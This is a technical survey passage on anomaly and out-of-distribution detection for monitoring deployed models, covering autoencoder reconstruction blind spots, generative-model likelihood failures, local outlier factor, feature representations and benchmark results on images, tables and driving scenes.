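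An autoencoder with ReLU units can reconstruct inputs far outside its training data accurately, because a ReLU network becomes linear far from that data. As an input moves outwards in a straight line, the units eventually stop switching on or off, and the network applies the same linear formula from there on. Suppose the normal inputs lie on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (3, 3). The encoder outputs the average of the two variables, or zero if the average is negative, and the decoder copies this number twice. This network reconstructs every normal input perfectly, but it also reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly, so reconstruction error would not flag that point as an anomaly.

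Sigmoid units avoid this kind of extrapolation because their outputs level off. The decoder's output is a weighted sum of numbers between 0 and 1, so it stays within a fixed range. If that range ended at 4, the input (1000, 1000) would have an error of nearly two million. In Bouman and Heskes's test with one cluster, the region of low error ended where the data ended.

With two clusters, both the ReLU and sigmoid networks had a region of low error in the gap between the clusters. In the sigmoid network, the units that described one cluster overlapped with those that described the other, which created a band across the gap where the error was lower than for many, but not all, normal points. Bouman and Heskes conclude that smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid are generally safer for anomaly detection than ReLU, but they make deep networks harder to train.

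### Images that the network takes for digits

Bouman and Heskes then trained autoencoders with two latent coordinates on selected MNIST digits. The encoder and decoder each had two convolutional layers with ReLU units, except for a sigmoid at the output, which kept pixel values between 0 and 1. To find blind spots, they decoded a grid of points in latent space into artificial images, passed each image through the whole autoencoder and measured the error.

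Bouman and Heskes used 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits and found a region of low error outside the area where those digits lay. An image decoded from the point (−4.2, −5.2) shared some features with the three digits but did not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any normal image was 8.47, about 600 times as high. (They define the error as an average over pixels, which cannot exceed 1 here, so these figures are presumably sums.) No error threshold could flag this image without also flagging every normal image.

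When the normal digits were 0 and 1, a small region of low error lay on the border between the two. An image from this region mixed features of a 0 and a 1, yet its error was 0.022, far below the minimum of 1.61 on normal images. Another region of low error, at the edge of the 1s, contained few training images but produced a slanted 1, which is a generalisation most users would want.

The failure did not occur every time. It depended on the digits chosen as normal and on the random seed that set the network's initial weights. In some runs, regions of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next.

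This inconsistency makes the problem difficult to rule out. Two networks could have the same errors on every held-out normal image and still differ on an anomaly, so finding the difference requires testing on anomalies. Even then, a network that detects one kind of anomaly may miss another. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well before relying on it. They suggest searching over a grid when there are two latent coordinates, and using projected gradient descent for larger latent spaces. Such a search can find anomalies the autoencoder would miss, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

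Bouman and Heskes took their constructed images from the decoder's own outputs, where images that the network can rebuild are most likely to be found, so these images do not show how often the failure happens by chance. The results on real digits and jets show that ordinary anomalies can have low errors too, as do results on medical images. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) compares detectors on seven medical data sets. A plain autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.859 on brain tumours, but only 0.675 and 0.564 on two collections of chest X-rays. On Camelyon16, a collection of lymph-node tissue images, it scored 0.368, which means that in about 63% of pairs of one normal and one anomalous image, the normal image had the larger error.

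### Simple images can look more normal than normal ones

Likelihood seems a more principled score than reconstruction error, because a model that gives high probability to its training data must give less to other data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data. They trained one such model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection.

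Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. The photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image, since each image has 3,072 dimensions. In a second test, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave 2.958 for new clothing pictures and 1.833 for handwritten digits. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN failed in the same way, and averaging five Glow models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

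Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to pixel variance. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. Summed over all pixels, the variance in the first colour channel was 49.6 for the house numbers and 61.9 for the photographs. If the model's density is highest near the mean, images clustered more tightly around that mean get a higher average likelihood.

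The same thing happens in one dimension. Under a standard normal distribution, the average log-likelihood of data with mean zero is a constant minus half their variance. Data from the distribution itself have variance 1, so they score 0.5 below the constant. Data from another distribution with mean zero and variance 0.25 score only 0.125 below it, so their average log-likelihood is higher.

If this explanation is right, reducing an image's contrast should raise its likelihood, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that making images greyer did so. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The mathematical argument is approximate, assumes equal means, and applies strictly only to a restricted version of Glow, so it does not prove that other models fail for the same reason.

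Reconstruction error has a similar weakness, which the CMS Collaboration calls complexity bias. An autoencoder tends to detect only anomalies that are more complex than its training data, because simpler ones are easy to reconstruct. Denouden and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their network trained on 1s, the simplest shape, separated the other digits almost perfectly, while the network trained on 8s had the lowest AUROC of the ten, 0.778. A blank or washed-out frame from a deployed camera might therefore get a lower anomaly score than an ordinary scene. A lower limit on a window's average score, like NannyML's, could catch a run of such frames.

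### Adding distance in latent space

To catch anomalies that lie close to the surface the decoder can produce but far from the normal data, Denouden and colleagues add a second term to the score, the Mahalanobis distance between the input's latent coordinates and the mean of the reference set. This distance accounts for the variance of each coordinate and the correlations between them. In a linear autoencoder, its square is the T² score of PCA. The combined score is the sum of the distance and the reconstruction error, each divided by its standard deviation on normal validation data.

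At the bottleneck size that suited reconstruction error best for each digit, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. The AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3 and from 0.778 to 0.836 for the digit 8, but fell from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5. The average over all ten digits rose only from 0.917 to about 0.928. For the digits 0 and 2, the combined score helped most at medium bottleneck sizes and lowered the AUROC at the largest. For the digit 2, the AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.937 with 64 latent coordinates but fell from 0.691 to 0.662 with 512.

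This adds little computation, since the monitor needs only one mean and one covariance matrix. But the distance does not help with anomalies in the gaps between groups of normal data. For example, Bouman and Heskes's cross between a 0 and a 1 came from the border between the two digits, so its distance from the overall mean could well be typical of normal data. Denouden and colleagues did not test this case, because they trained each network on a single digit.

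### Rebuilding inputs from stored normal patterns

A decoder can be good enough to turn abnormal coordinates into an accurate copy of an anomaly. To address this, Gong and colleagues place a memory of stored patterns between the encoder and the decoder. The memory module compares the encoder's output with each pattern, gives the most similar patterns the largest weights, and passes only the weighted average to the decoder. The patterns adjust during training to represent typical normal inputs, then stay fixed.

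The weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so the average cannot lie outside the region that the stored patterns enclose. This prevents the kind of extrapolation that let a ReLU network rebuild (1000, 1000). A mixture of many patterns could still reproduce an anomaly, so the module sets weights below a cut-off to zero. The cut-off is between 1% and 3% with 100 stored patterns. A penalty during training also favours using few patterns at a time.

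Gong and colleagues tested the method on five data sets from three tasks, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and report that it was highly effective. They found the number of patterns mattered little as long as it was large enough. Bouman and Heskes agree that a memory can limit unwanted extrapolation, but say it severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct data and makes training considerably more complex. Worse reconstruction of normal inputs raises the threshold, which can offset some of the benefit.

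### Penalising low error away from the data

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, change the training loss itself, so that it discourages low error on inputs unlike the reference set. Their normalised autoencoder treats the reconstruction error E(x) as defining a probability distribution:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Ω

Ω is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Inputs with low error have high probability, but the total is fixed, so low error on anomalies takes probability away from normal data. Maximising the likelihood of the reference set therefore lowers the error on normal inputs and raises it elsewhere.

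Computing Ω directly is infeasible, so training generates inputs that the current network rebuilds well. It starts from some points and repeatedly moves them towards lower error, with added noise. The loss is the average error on reference inputs minus the average error on the generated ones. Each training step therefore searches for blind spots and raises the error there. Yoon and colleagues report that the resulting network is much less prone to rebuilding outliers.

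The CMS Collaboration found this method unstable on its jets. The network could keep lowering the loss by increasing the error on generated inputs, until both errors grew without limit. A modified loss prevented this, but after about 4,000 passes through the data, the AUROC began to fall while the difference between the two errors stayed near zero, so the loss didn't indicate when to stop training.

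The collaboration's own version minimises the Wasserstein distance between the generated inputs and the reference data, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. This distance was lowest when detection was best, so an operator can use it to decide when to stop training without having any anomalies. On the task where the plain autoencoder had scored close to 0.5, this version separated the two kinds of jet well across a range of dark-matter models, and it matched or outperformed the normalised autoencoders. It performed equally well when every hidden layer was larger than the input, so a bottleneck is not necessary if training controls the reconstruction error outside the reference data.

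The method mainly adds computing time in training, which can take up to ten times as long as for a normalised autoencoder. Calculating the Wasserstein distance takes about 90% of that time. Scoring a new input takes no more computation than with a plain autoencoder. The number of variables may be a bigger obstacle. The error in estimating the distance from n samples shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d), where d is the number of variables. With the eight variables of a jet, halving the error takes about 256 times as many samples, and for images with hundreds of pixels the exact method would be infeasible. The CMS Collaboration suggests an approximation that averages distances along single directions, but leaves testing it to future work.

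### A comparison with other detectors

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared a plain autoencoder with seven other detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which a program trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) lands a small spacecraft. They trained each detector on 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and a gradual change in how the craft moves, with 20 flights for each. Flights lasted at most 500 steps, and every fault began at step 166. To measure the AUROC, they compared scores after the fault with scores from the same time steps of normal flights, so that a detector got no credit for scores that rise during every flight.

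| Detector | Average AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor of the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Density of normal data | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Disagreement between predictors | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Growth of differences between flights | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum of deviations | 0.495 | 145.5 |

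The autoencoder ranked fifth and was not the best detector for any of the nine faults. With a threshold set to catch 95% of faulty steps, it flagged an average of 67% of normal ones. This share ranged from 3% on its best fault to 95% on its worst, where it was no better than chance. It raised alarms after an average of 130 steps, sooner than the top-ranked detector, whose threshold was unusually strict.

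Part of the gap comes from what each detector measures. One fault replaced each sensor reading with an earlier one. Every delayed reading is normal in itself, so a detector that scores single readings can't detect the fault. The next-state predictor, which takes account of the program's actions, did best on this fault, though its AUROC was only 0.697. Mittag and colleagues tested one trained program in one simulation with eight variables, so the ranking could differ for images or other tasks.

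## Local outlier factor: comparing an input's surroundings with its neighbours' surroundings

PCA and autoencoders describe the reference set with a surface, and can miss an anomaly that lies close to that surface. The local outlier factor (LOF) instead uses distances between an input and the reference points. It estimates how densely reference points surround the input, does the same for the input's nearest neighbours, and divides the neighbours' density by the input's. A score near 1 means the input's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', while a score well above 1 means the input is more isolated than its neighbours.

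### Why one distance threshold fails

A simpler score is the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) show in *LOF* that distance thresholds fail when normal data have both dense and sparse regions. Their example has 502 points in two dimensions: a sparse cluster of 400, a dense cluster of 100, one point far from both clusters, and one just outside the dense cluster. A good detector should flag only the two single points.

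"LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers" tests a rule that flags a point if at least a given percentage of the data lies farther than a distance D from it. The example data has a sparse cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster, and an outlier just outside the dense cluster. Suppose the gap between the outlier and the dense cluster is smaller than the spacing between points in the sparse cluster. If D is smaller than the gap, neither the outlier nor any point in the sparse cluster has a neighbour within D, so a rule that flags the outlier also flags all 400 sparse points. If D is larger than the gap, the outlier has neighbours in the dense cluster, often more than a point in the sparse cluster has, so any percentage that flags the outlier also flags many normal points.

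A reference set of chest X-rays could have the same structure. Images from a hospital's fixed scanner may resemble each other closely, while images from portable machines vary more. A threshold loose enough to accept normal portable images could also accept a slightly faulty image from the fixed scanner.

### How to compute the score

The only setting is k, the number of neighbours. To score an input x against a reference set:

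1. For each reference point o, find its k-distance, d_k(o), which is the distance to its kth nearest neighbour among the other reference points.
2. Find N_k(x), the k reference points nearest to x. If several points tie for kth place, include them all.
3. Compute the reachability distance from x to each neighbour o, which is the ordinary distance d(x, o) or the neighbour's k-distance, whichever is larger:

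   reach_k(x, o) = max(d_k(o), d(x, o))

4. Compute the local reachability density, the inverse of the average reachability distance:

   lrd_k(x) = 1 / [ (1/|N_k(x)|) · Σ reach_k(x, o) ]

5. Compute the same density for each neighbour from the neighbour's own nearest reference points, and average the ratios:

   LOF_k(x) = (1/|N_k(x)|) · Σ lrd_k(o) / lrd_k(x)

Both sums run over the neighbours o in N_k(x). The reachability distance treats all points very close to o as equally far from it, which reduces random fluctuations in the density estimate. A larger k smooths the estimate more.

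### A worked example

The table works through two cases with k = 2. In both, the new input lies 3 from its nearest neighbour.

| | Dense reference set | Sparse reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Reference points | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 10, 20, 30 |
| New input | 6 | 33 |
| Its two nearest neighbours | 3 and 2 | 30 and 20 |
| Distances to them | 3 and 4 | 3 and 13 |
| Their k-distances | 2 and 1 | 20 and 10 |
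| Reachability distances | 3 and 4 | 20 and 13 |
| Average for the new input | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| Average for each neighbour | 1.5 | 15 |
| LOF | 3.5/1.5 ≈ 2.3 | 16.5/15 = 1.1 |

The input 6 is isolated compared with points that lie 1 apart, but 33 is unremarkable among points that lie 10 apart.

We can put both groups in one reference set by moving the sparse group to 1000, 1010, 1020 and 1030 and its new input to 1033. The average distance to the two nearest neighbours is 3.5 for the input 6, 8 for the input 1033, and between 10 and 15 for the normal points of the sparse group. Any distance threshold that flags 6 therefore also flags every normal point in the sparse group. The LOF scores are still 2.3 for 6 and 1.1 for 1033.

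LOF is a ratio, so multiplying all distances by the same factor doesn't change it. Breunig and colleagues prove that the score of a point deep inside a cluster lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, where 1 + ε is the largest reachability distance in the cluster divided by the smallest. In an evenly spaced cluster, ε is small and the scores are close to 1. If a point lies outside a cluster, and the shortest reachability distance to its neighbours is four times the longest one between those neighbours and their own neighbours, its LOF is at least 4.

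### Outliers in one data set, or new inputs against a reference set

Breunig and colleagues designed LOF to find outliers within a single data set, where any point can be a neighbour of any other. A monitor should instead keep the reference set fixed and choose neighbours only from it, so that new inputs are never neighbours of one another. Researchers often call this novelty detection.

The difference matters when many new inputs change in the same way. Suppose a sensor normally reads 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a fault makes it report values from 100 upwards. With k = 2, the faulty readings get these scores:

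| Faulty readings | LOF if pooled with the reference set | LOF against the reference set alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 65 |
| 100, 101 | 33 | 65 to 66 |
| 100, 101, 102 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 65 to 66 |
| 100, 101, 102, 103 | 1 | 65 to 67 |

When the software pools the data, the third faulty reading gives every faulty point two faulty neighbours. The faulty points then form their own cluster, and their scores drop to about 1. Because of this effect, known as masking, a lasting shift would soon look normal, although a brief fault would stand out.

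Breunig and colleagues show the same effect in a data set with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The points in the group of 10 are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. The points in the group of 35 become outliers only from k = 45, when their neighbourhoods include both small groups and some points from the large one. To detect a shift in pooled data, k would therefore have to be at least as large as the number of shifted inputs, which grows as long as the shift lasts.

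Masking can return if the operator regularly adds recent inputs to the reference set. Once the set contains more than k similar faulty inputs, new inputs like them may score close to 1. The operator should check that new data are normal before adding them.

### How many neighbours to use

A point's LOF can both rise and fall as k grows. Breunig and colleagues recommend a k of at least 10, because with smaller values some points drawn from a uniform distribution score well above 1. They suggest computing LOF for a range of k and taking the highest score, since an average or a minimum can hide that a point stands out at some values of k. For most of their data sets, a range starting between 10 and 20 worked well. A monitor that uses the highest score needs a threshold based on scores computed the same way, because taking the maximum also raises the scores of normal inputs.

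With a fixed reference set, k also determines how large a group must be to count as normal. Suppose a reference set of adult chest X-rays includes 15 images of infants. With k = 10, a new infant image can have ten infant neighbours in equally sparse surroundings, so its score is close to 1. With k = 30, at least half its neighbours are adult images. If these lie in a much denser region, the score rises and the monitor may flag a normal infant image. A large k is safer if the 15 images are faulty ones that nobody removed, because with a small k the monitor would accept more new images with the same fault.

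### Where to put the threshold

No single LOF value separates normal from anomalous inputs in every data set. Breunig and colleagues computed LOF for 375 players in Germany's top football league, using games played, goals per game and position. The league's top goalscorer had the highest LOF, 1.87. Hans-Jörg Butt, the only goalkeeper to have scored any goals, ranked third at 1.67. His seven goals would be ordinary for an attacker but were very unusual for a goalkeeper. In ice-hockey statistics, the highest LOF was 2.4 for one choice of three variables and 6.0 for another. A threshold of 2 would have flagged several hockey players but no footballers.

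As with reconstruction error, the operator should set the threshold on held-out normal data, because a reference point scored as a new input would have itself as a neighbour at distance zero, making its score too low. Even a good threshold controls only the average false-alarm rate. If density varies more among portable X-rays than among images from the fixed scanner, normal portable images may cause most of the false alarms. A separate threshold for each type of machine would correct this.

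The threshold should also come from the software that the monitor runs. Campos, Zimek and colleagues (2016) note in *On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* that implementations give slightly different results, depending on whether they count a point as its own neighbour and how they handle ties and duplicates.

### Duplicate inputs

If a reference point has at least k exact duplicates in the reference set, all its reachability distances can be zero and its density infinite. A new input close to such points gets an infinite score, however small the difference. If the new input is identical to them, its score is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

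Tables often contain duplicates. If the only variable is the hour of the day, encoded as a point on a circle, thousands of records share 24 positions. Breunig and colleagues suggest a k-distance that counts distinct positions instead of points. With k = 2, every valid hour then has an LOF of 1. The faulty input (0, 0), which PCA rebuilt without error, has an LOF of about 3.8, because it is 1 unit from the circle while neighbouring hours are 0.26 units apart.

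### Memory and search time

A PCA monitor that reduces 512 variables to 32 stores about 17,000 numbers, whatever the size of the reference set. An LOF monitor has to store the whole reference set. For 100,000 images with 512 numbers each, that is 51 million numbers, or about 200 megabytes at four bytes per number. It also computes the k-distance and density of every reference point in advance and stores them, so scoring a new input takes only one search for its k nearest neighbours.

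A simple search measures the distance to all 100,000 reference points. An index can avoid most of these comparisons, but mainly when there are few variables. In Breunig and colleagues' tests, the total search time grew almost in proportion to the number of points for data with 2 or 5 variables, but the index became much less effective with 10 or 20.

The operator could also keep a random tenth of the reference set. This lowers all densities by a similar factor, so LOF stays roughly the same for most inputs. But a group of 50 unusual but normal images would shrink to about 5, fewer than the number of neighbours LOF usually uses, so new images of that kind might trigger false alarms.

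### Why distances become alike in high dimensions

Suppose an input has d independent variables, each with a standard normal distribution. The squared difference between two random inputs averages 2 per variable, so the typical distance between them is √(2d). The standard deviation of this distance is close to 1 for any d. Suppose an anomaly has a value of 5 for one variable, which is five standard deviations from the mean, and ordinary values for the rest. Its typical distance from a normal input is √(2d + 24).

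| Number of variables | Typical distance between two normal inputs | Typical distance from the anomaly to a normal input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| 3,072 | 78.4 | 78.5 |

The anomaly is far from every other point when there are two variables, but with 3,072 variables, the number in a small colour photograph, the anomaly adds less than 0.2 to its distances from other points, which already vary by about 1. All the distances are nearly the same, so their ratio, and therefore LOF, stays close to 1.

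Real data are less extreme because their variables are correlated and so carry less independent variation than their number suggests. Breunig and colleagues found reasonable outliers, with scores of up to 7, among television images described by 64 colour measurements. In a talk about the comparison by Campos and colleagues, Zimek (2016) showed that neighbour-based detectors did not get steadily worse with more variables, across data sets with 5 to 1,555 of them. The data set with 5 variables was among the hardest, and the one with 1,555 was of medium difficulty.

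For images, operators usually compress the inputs first by using PCA, an autoencoder or features from a trained network. Reducing each image from 3,072 numbers to 32 cuts the memory and the computation per distance by a factor of 96. LOF can then detect inputs that fall in a gap between groups of normal data, which the Mahalanobis distance from a single overall mean can miss.

Compression can also hide an anomaly from LOF. For example, PCA maps the unusual input (1, −1) to the centre of the reference data. A monitor that uses LOF after compression should also check the reconstruction error.

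### Comparisons with other detectors

Campos and colleagues compared LOF with 11 other neighbour-based detectors on 23 data sets. Zimek reports that they tested values of k from 1 to 100 on about 1,000 variants of these data sets, in more than 1.3 million experiments. LOF was significantly better than three of the other detectors at the 95% confidence level, and none was significantly better than LOF. This test used the best k for each detector and data set, which the researchers could find only because they already knew which points were anomalies. When they averaged results over all values of k, plain nearest-neighbour distance did better than LOF.

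*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2024) summarises several other comparisons of detectors. ADBench, by Han and colleagues (2022), tested 14 unsupervised detectors with default settings on 47 tables and found no significant differences between them. Steinbuss and Böhm (2021) compared four detectors on data with artificial anomalies. LOF was best for local anomalies, which lie in sparse spots near dense regions. Nearest-neighbour distance and isolation forest were best for global anomalies, which are far from all normal data. Isolation forest scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest.

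Bouman and colleagues ran 33 detectors on 52 real tabular data sets and averaged each detector's AUROC over a range of reasonable settings. They then grouped the data sets by which detectors did well on them. Detectors designed for local anomalies did well on 17 data sets. The table shows the average AUROC, with the rank among the 33 detectors in brackets.

| Detector | All data sets | 17 "local" data sets |
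|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 0.770 (1) | 0.646 (14) |
| Average nearest-neighbour distance | 0.741 (8) | 0.737 (1) |
| Autoencoder | 0.719 (14) | 0.565 (23) |
| PCA | 0.700 (19) | 0.513 (32) |
| LOF, highest score over a range of k | 0.643 (25) | 0.708 (5) |
| LOF | 0.617 (26) | 0.695 (8) |

LOF beat PCA and the autoencoder by a wide margin on the local data sets but ranked well below both overall. These figures imply that LOF's average AUROC on the remaining data sets was only about 0.58. The 17 local data sets are those on which LOF and similar detectors did well, so the grouping favours LOF. Even so, plain nearest-neighbour distance scored higher than LOF on them, though not significantly.

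Bouman and colleagues suggest that LOF did better in Campos and colleagues' comparison because anomalies were rarer there, which reduces masking. In several of Bouman and colleagues' own data sets, more than a third of the points are anomalies, and they scored each data set as a whole, so anomalies could be neighbours of one another. Masking can hurt LOF more than it hurts a score based on plain distance. If we pool the readings 0, 1, 2 and 3 with the anomalies 100, 110, 120 and 130, every point has an LOF of 1 for k = 2, but the average distance to the two nearest neighbours is still 10 to 15 for the anomalies and 1 to 1.5 for the normal readings.

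A monitor with a clean, fixed reference set avoids this kind of masking, so LOF may do better in deployment than it did when it ranked 26th. An operator can compare LOF with plain distance with little extra computation, because both use the same neighbour search. The comparison needs held-out normal data and examples of likely faults, such as blurred or overexposed images.

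## Raw inputs, network features or language-model activations: what the score is computed on

PCA, autoencoders and LOF all take a list of numbers, and the same input can be described by different lists. For an image, the list may hold the pixel values or the features, which are the numbers a trained network computes in an inner layer (also called an embedding). That network can be the deployed model or a separate pretrained one. Tests of whole windows can also use the deployed model's outputs.

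The representation a detector scores can matter as much as the choice of detector. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) used one kind of density model to detect unfamiliar objects on the road. The model's AUROC was 0.42 on the features of one autoencoder and 0.96 on those of a large pretrained network.

### What pixels and features keep

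Raw pixels keep everything in the image, but the pixel distance between two images gives every pixel equal weight. Suppose an image has 40,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1. If the whole image becomes brighter by 0.1, its squared distance from the original is 40,000 × 0.1² = 400. If an unfamiliar object changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, the squared distance is only 100 × 0.5² = 25. A score based on pixel distance would therefore be much more sensitive to the lighting than to the object.

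A classifier's features depend more on what the image shows, because training rewards features that separate the classes from each other, though not from anything else. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image network to 95% accuracy on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. They then gave it photographs of dogs, whose features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance, computed on these features, separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The photographs contain plenty of information that distinguishes dogs from cats, but classifying airplanes, cats and trucks did not require it.

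*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes a related argument about models trained on a single kind of image. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help a model tell one disease from another. The paper proves that if training keeps only the information needed for classification, the features contain no information about the kind of image. A monitor using these features could not tell a chest X-ray from a photograph of a cat. Real networks rarely discard unneeded information so completely, and the paper also derives bounds for partial collapse.

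A separate network trained on many kinds of images is more likely to have features that distinguish dogs from cats or fog from clear weather. It also works when the operator has no access to the deployed model's inner layers. However, it requires extra computation and may react to differences that do not affect the deployed model.

### The PCA residual of a classifier's features

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the PCA residual with a classifier's outputs. The last layer of a classifier turns a list of features x into one number per class, called a logit:

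l = Wᵀx + b

The model predicts the class with the largest logit. If there are more features than classes, some changes in x leave every logit the same, so no score based on logits alone can detect them. The residual can detect such changes, but it doesn't reflect which class the input resembles.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, works as follows:

1. Move the origin of the feature space so that the constant b disappears from the formula.
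2. Find the D directions along which the training features are largest on average, as PCA does.
3. Compute r, the length of the part of x outside the subspace that these directions span. Apart from the choice of origin, r² is the reconstruction error Q.
4. Multiply r by a constant α, the average largest logit on the training data divided by the average r.
5. Treat αr as the logit of an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, and compute the probability of that class:

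ViM(x) = exp(αr) / [exp(αr) + Σ exp(lᵢ)]

Suppose the largest logit averages 10 on the training data and r averages 2, so α = 5. If the other logits are negligible, an input with these values scores 0.5. If r rises to 3, αr becomes 15 and the score rises to 0.993. If r stays at 2 but the largest logit falls to 6, the score is 0.982. So either a large residual or a weak match to every class can raise the score.

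When there are at least 2,048 features, *In or Out?* (2023) follows Wang and colleagues in keeping 1,000 principal directions, far more than the two or three that often suffice for product measurements. Like any PCA residual, r does not change when an input moves along a kept direction.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ViM's average AUROC on four collections of unfamiliar images was 0.909, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method.

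Results are less favourable on harder tests. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to belong to none of its classes. They tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, with each threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that four of the detectors wrongly accepted, from the best classifier to the worst.

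| Detector | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|
| ViM | 68–87% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 75–92% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67–93% |
| Mahalanobis distance after scaling each feature list to length 1 | 65–82% |

Even the best combination accepted 64.4% of the images. These images are unusually hard because ImageNet's builders had mistaken each of them for a member of a known class. ViM accepted only 1.2% of a collection of plant images when used with one of the same classifiers. A low error rate on plants is therefore weak evidence of how a monitor would handle objects that closely resemble the training classes.

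### Nearest neighbours and LOF on features

Nearest-neighbour distance and LOF apply to network features unchanged, because they work on any list of numbers. Sun and colleagues introduced a feature-based nearest-neighbour score for deep networks in 2022, and it remains a common baseline.

A few unusual reference inputs can make a nearest-neighbour score miss an anomaly. Suppose the stored values of a single feature are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20. A new input at 19 is only 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so it can look normal. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes moving extreme stored features towards the centre, where most others lie. Like a larger k, this can cause false alarms if the extreme values come from rare but normal inputs, such as infant X-rays in a reference set of mostly adult X-rays.

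In 2019, Lin and Xu applied LOF to sentence features to find user requests of an unknown kind. LOF suits this task if some kinds of request vary more than others, as complaints vary more than questions about a shop's opening hours.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors, including plain nearest-neighbour distance but not LOF, so their comparison does not show whether LOF's density ratio would have helped. In the same comparison, dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance reduced the share of wrongly accepted images for seven of the eight classifiers, in one case from 93% to 75%.

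### A benchmark on driving scenes

Keser and colleagues compared several kinds of features for monitoring a car's camera. Their main reference set was the training images from Cityscapes, which are mostly German street scenes. They used held-out Cityscapes images as normal inputs and images from other collections as anomalies. The anomalous images showed unfamiliar objects on the road, fog, rain, snow, night scenes or Indian streets.

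The features came from four families of vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. CLIP was trained on images paired with text, DINO and DINOv2 on unlabelled images, and Grounding DINO on images with objects marked and described in words. Networks trained only on ImageNet and autoencoders trained on Cityscapes served as baselines.

They tried five detectors on each set of features. Two measure an image's similarity to the training images or to their average. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the normal data. A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, and a normalising flow estimates the density with a neural network. They did not test reconstruction error, the PCA residual or LOF, so the results mainly concern the choice of features.

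The table shows AUROC on four kinds of anomaly. The "real objects" are road hazards that a camera recorded. The other three kinds are objects, fog and rain that software added to Cityscapes images. The first row uses nearest-neighbour distance on a network that labels each pixel as road, car and so on. All other rows use a normalising flow.

| Features | Real objects | Added objects | Fog | Rain |
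|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving network's own | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50, from CLIP | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Swin, trained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Swin, from Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two ResNet-50 rows use the same type of network and detector, so the difference comes from how the features were trained. CLIP's features were better for objects but worse for fog and rain. This may be because CLIP learned to recognise objects under many conditions, which makes its features less sensitive to the weather.

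The autoencoder features did poorly. Across four latent-space sizes and all five detectors, the AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.77 for real objects and from 0.52 to 0.63 for rain. Keser and colleagues conclude that autoencoders trained on limited data don't capture enough of a complex scene. They used the autoencoders only to extract features, so scoring by reconstruction error might have given different results.

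Good features also need a suitable detector. On the added objects, Grounding DINO's features gave an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.76 with the four simpler detectors, but 0.99 with the normalising flow. An operator who tried only a simple detector could wrongly conclude that the features contained little information about the objects.

The best combination was less reliable on milder changes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, it detected every image with thick fog but missed 36% of those with light fog. It detected every image with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed 35% of those from a real rainy day. Keser and colleagues could identify this combination as the best only because they had known anomalies to test on.

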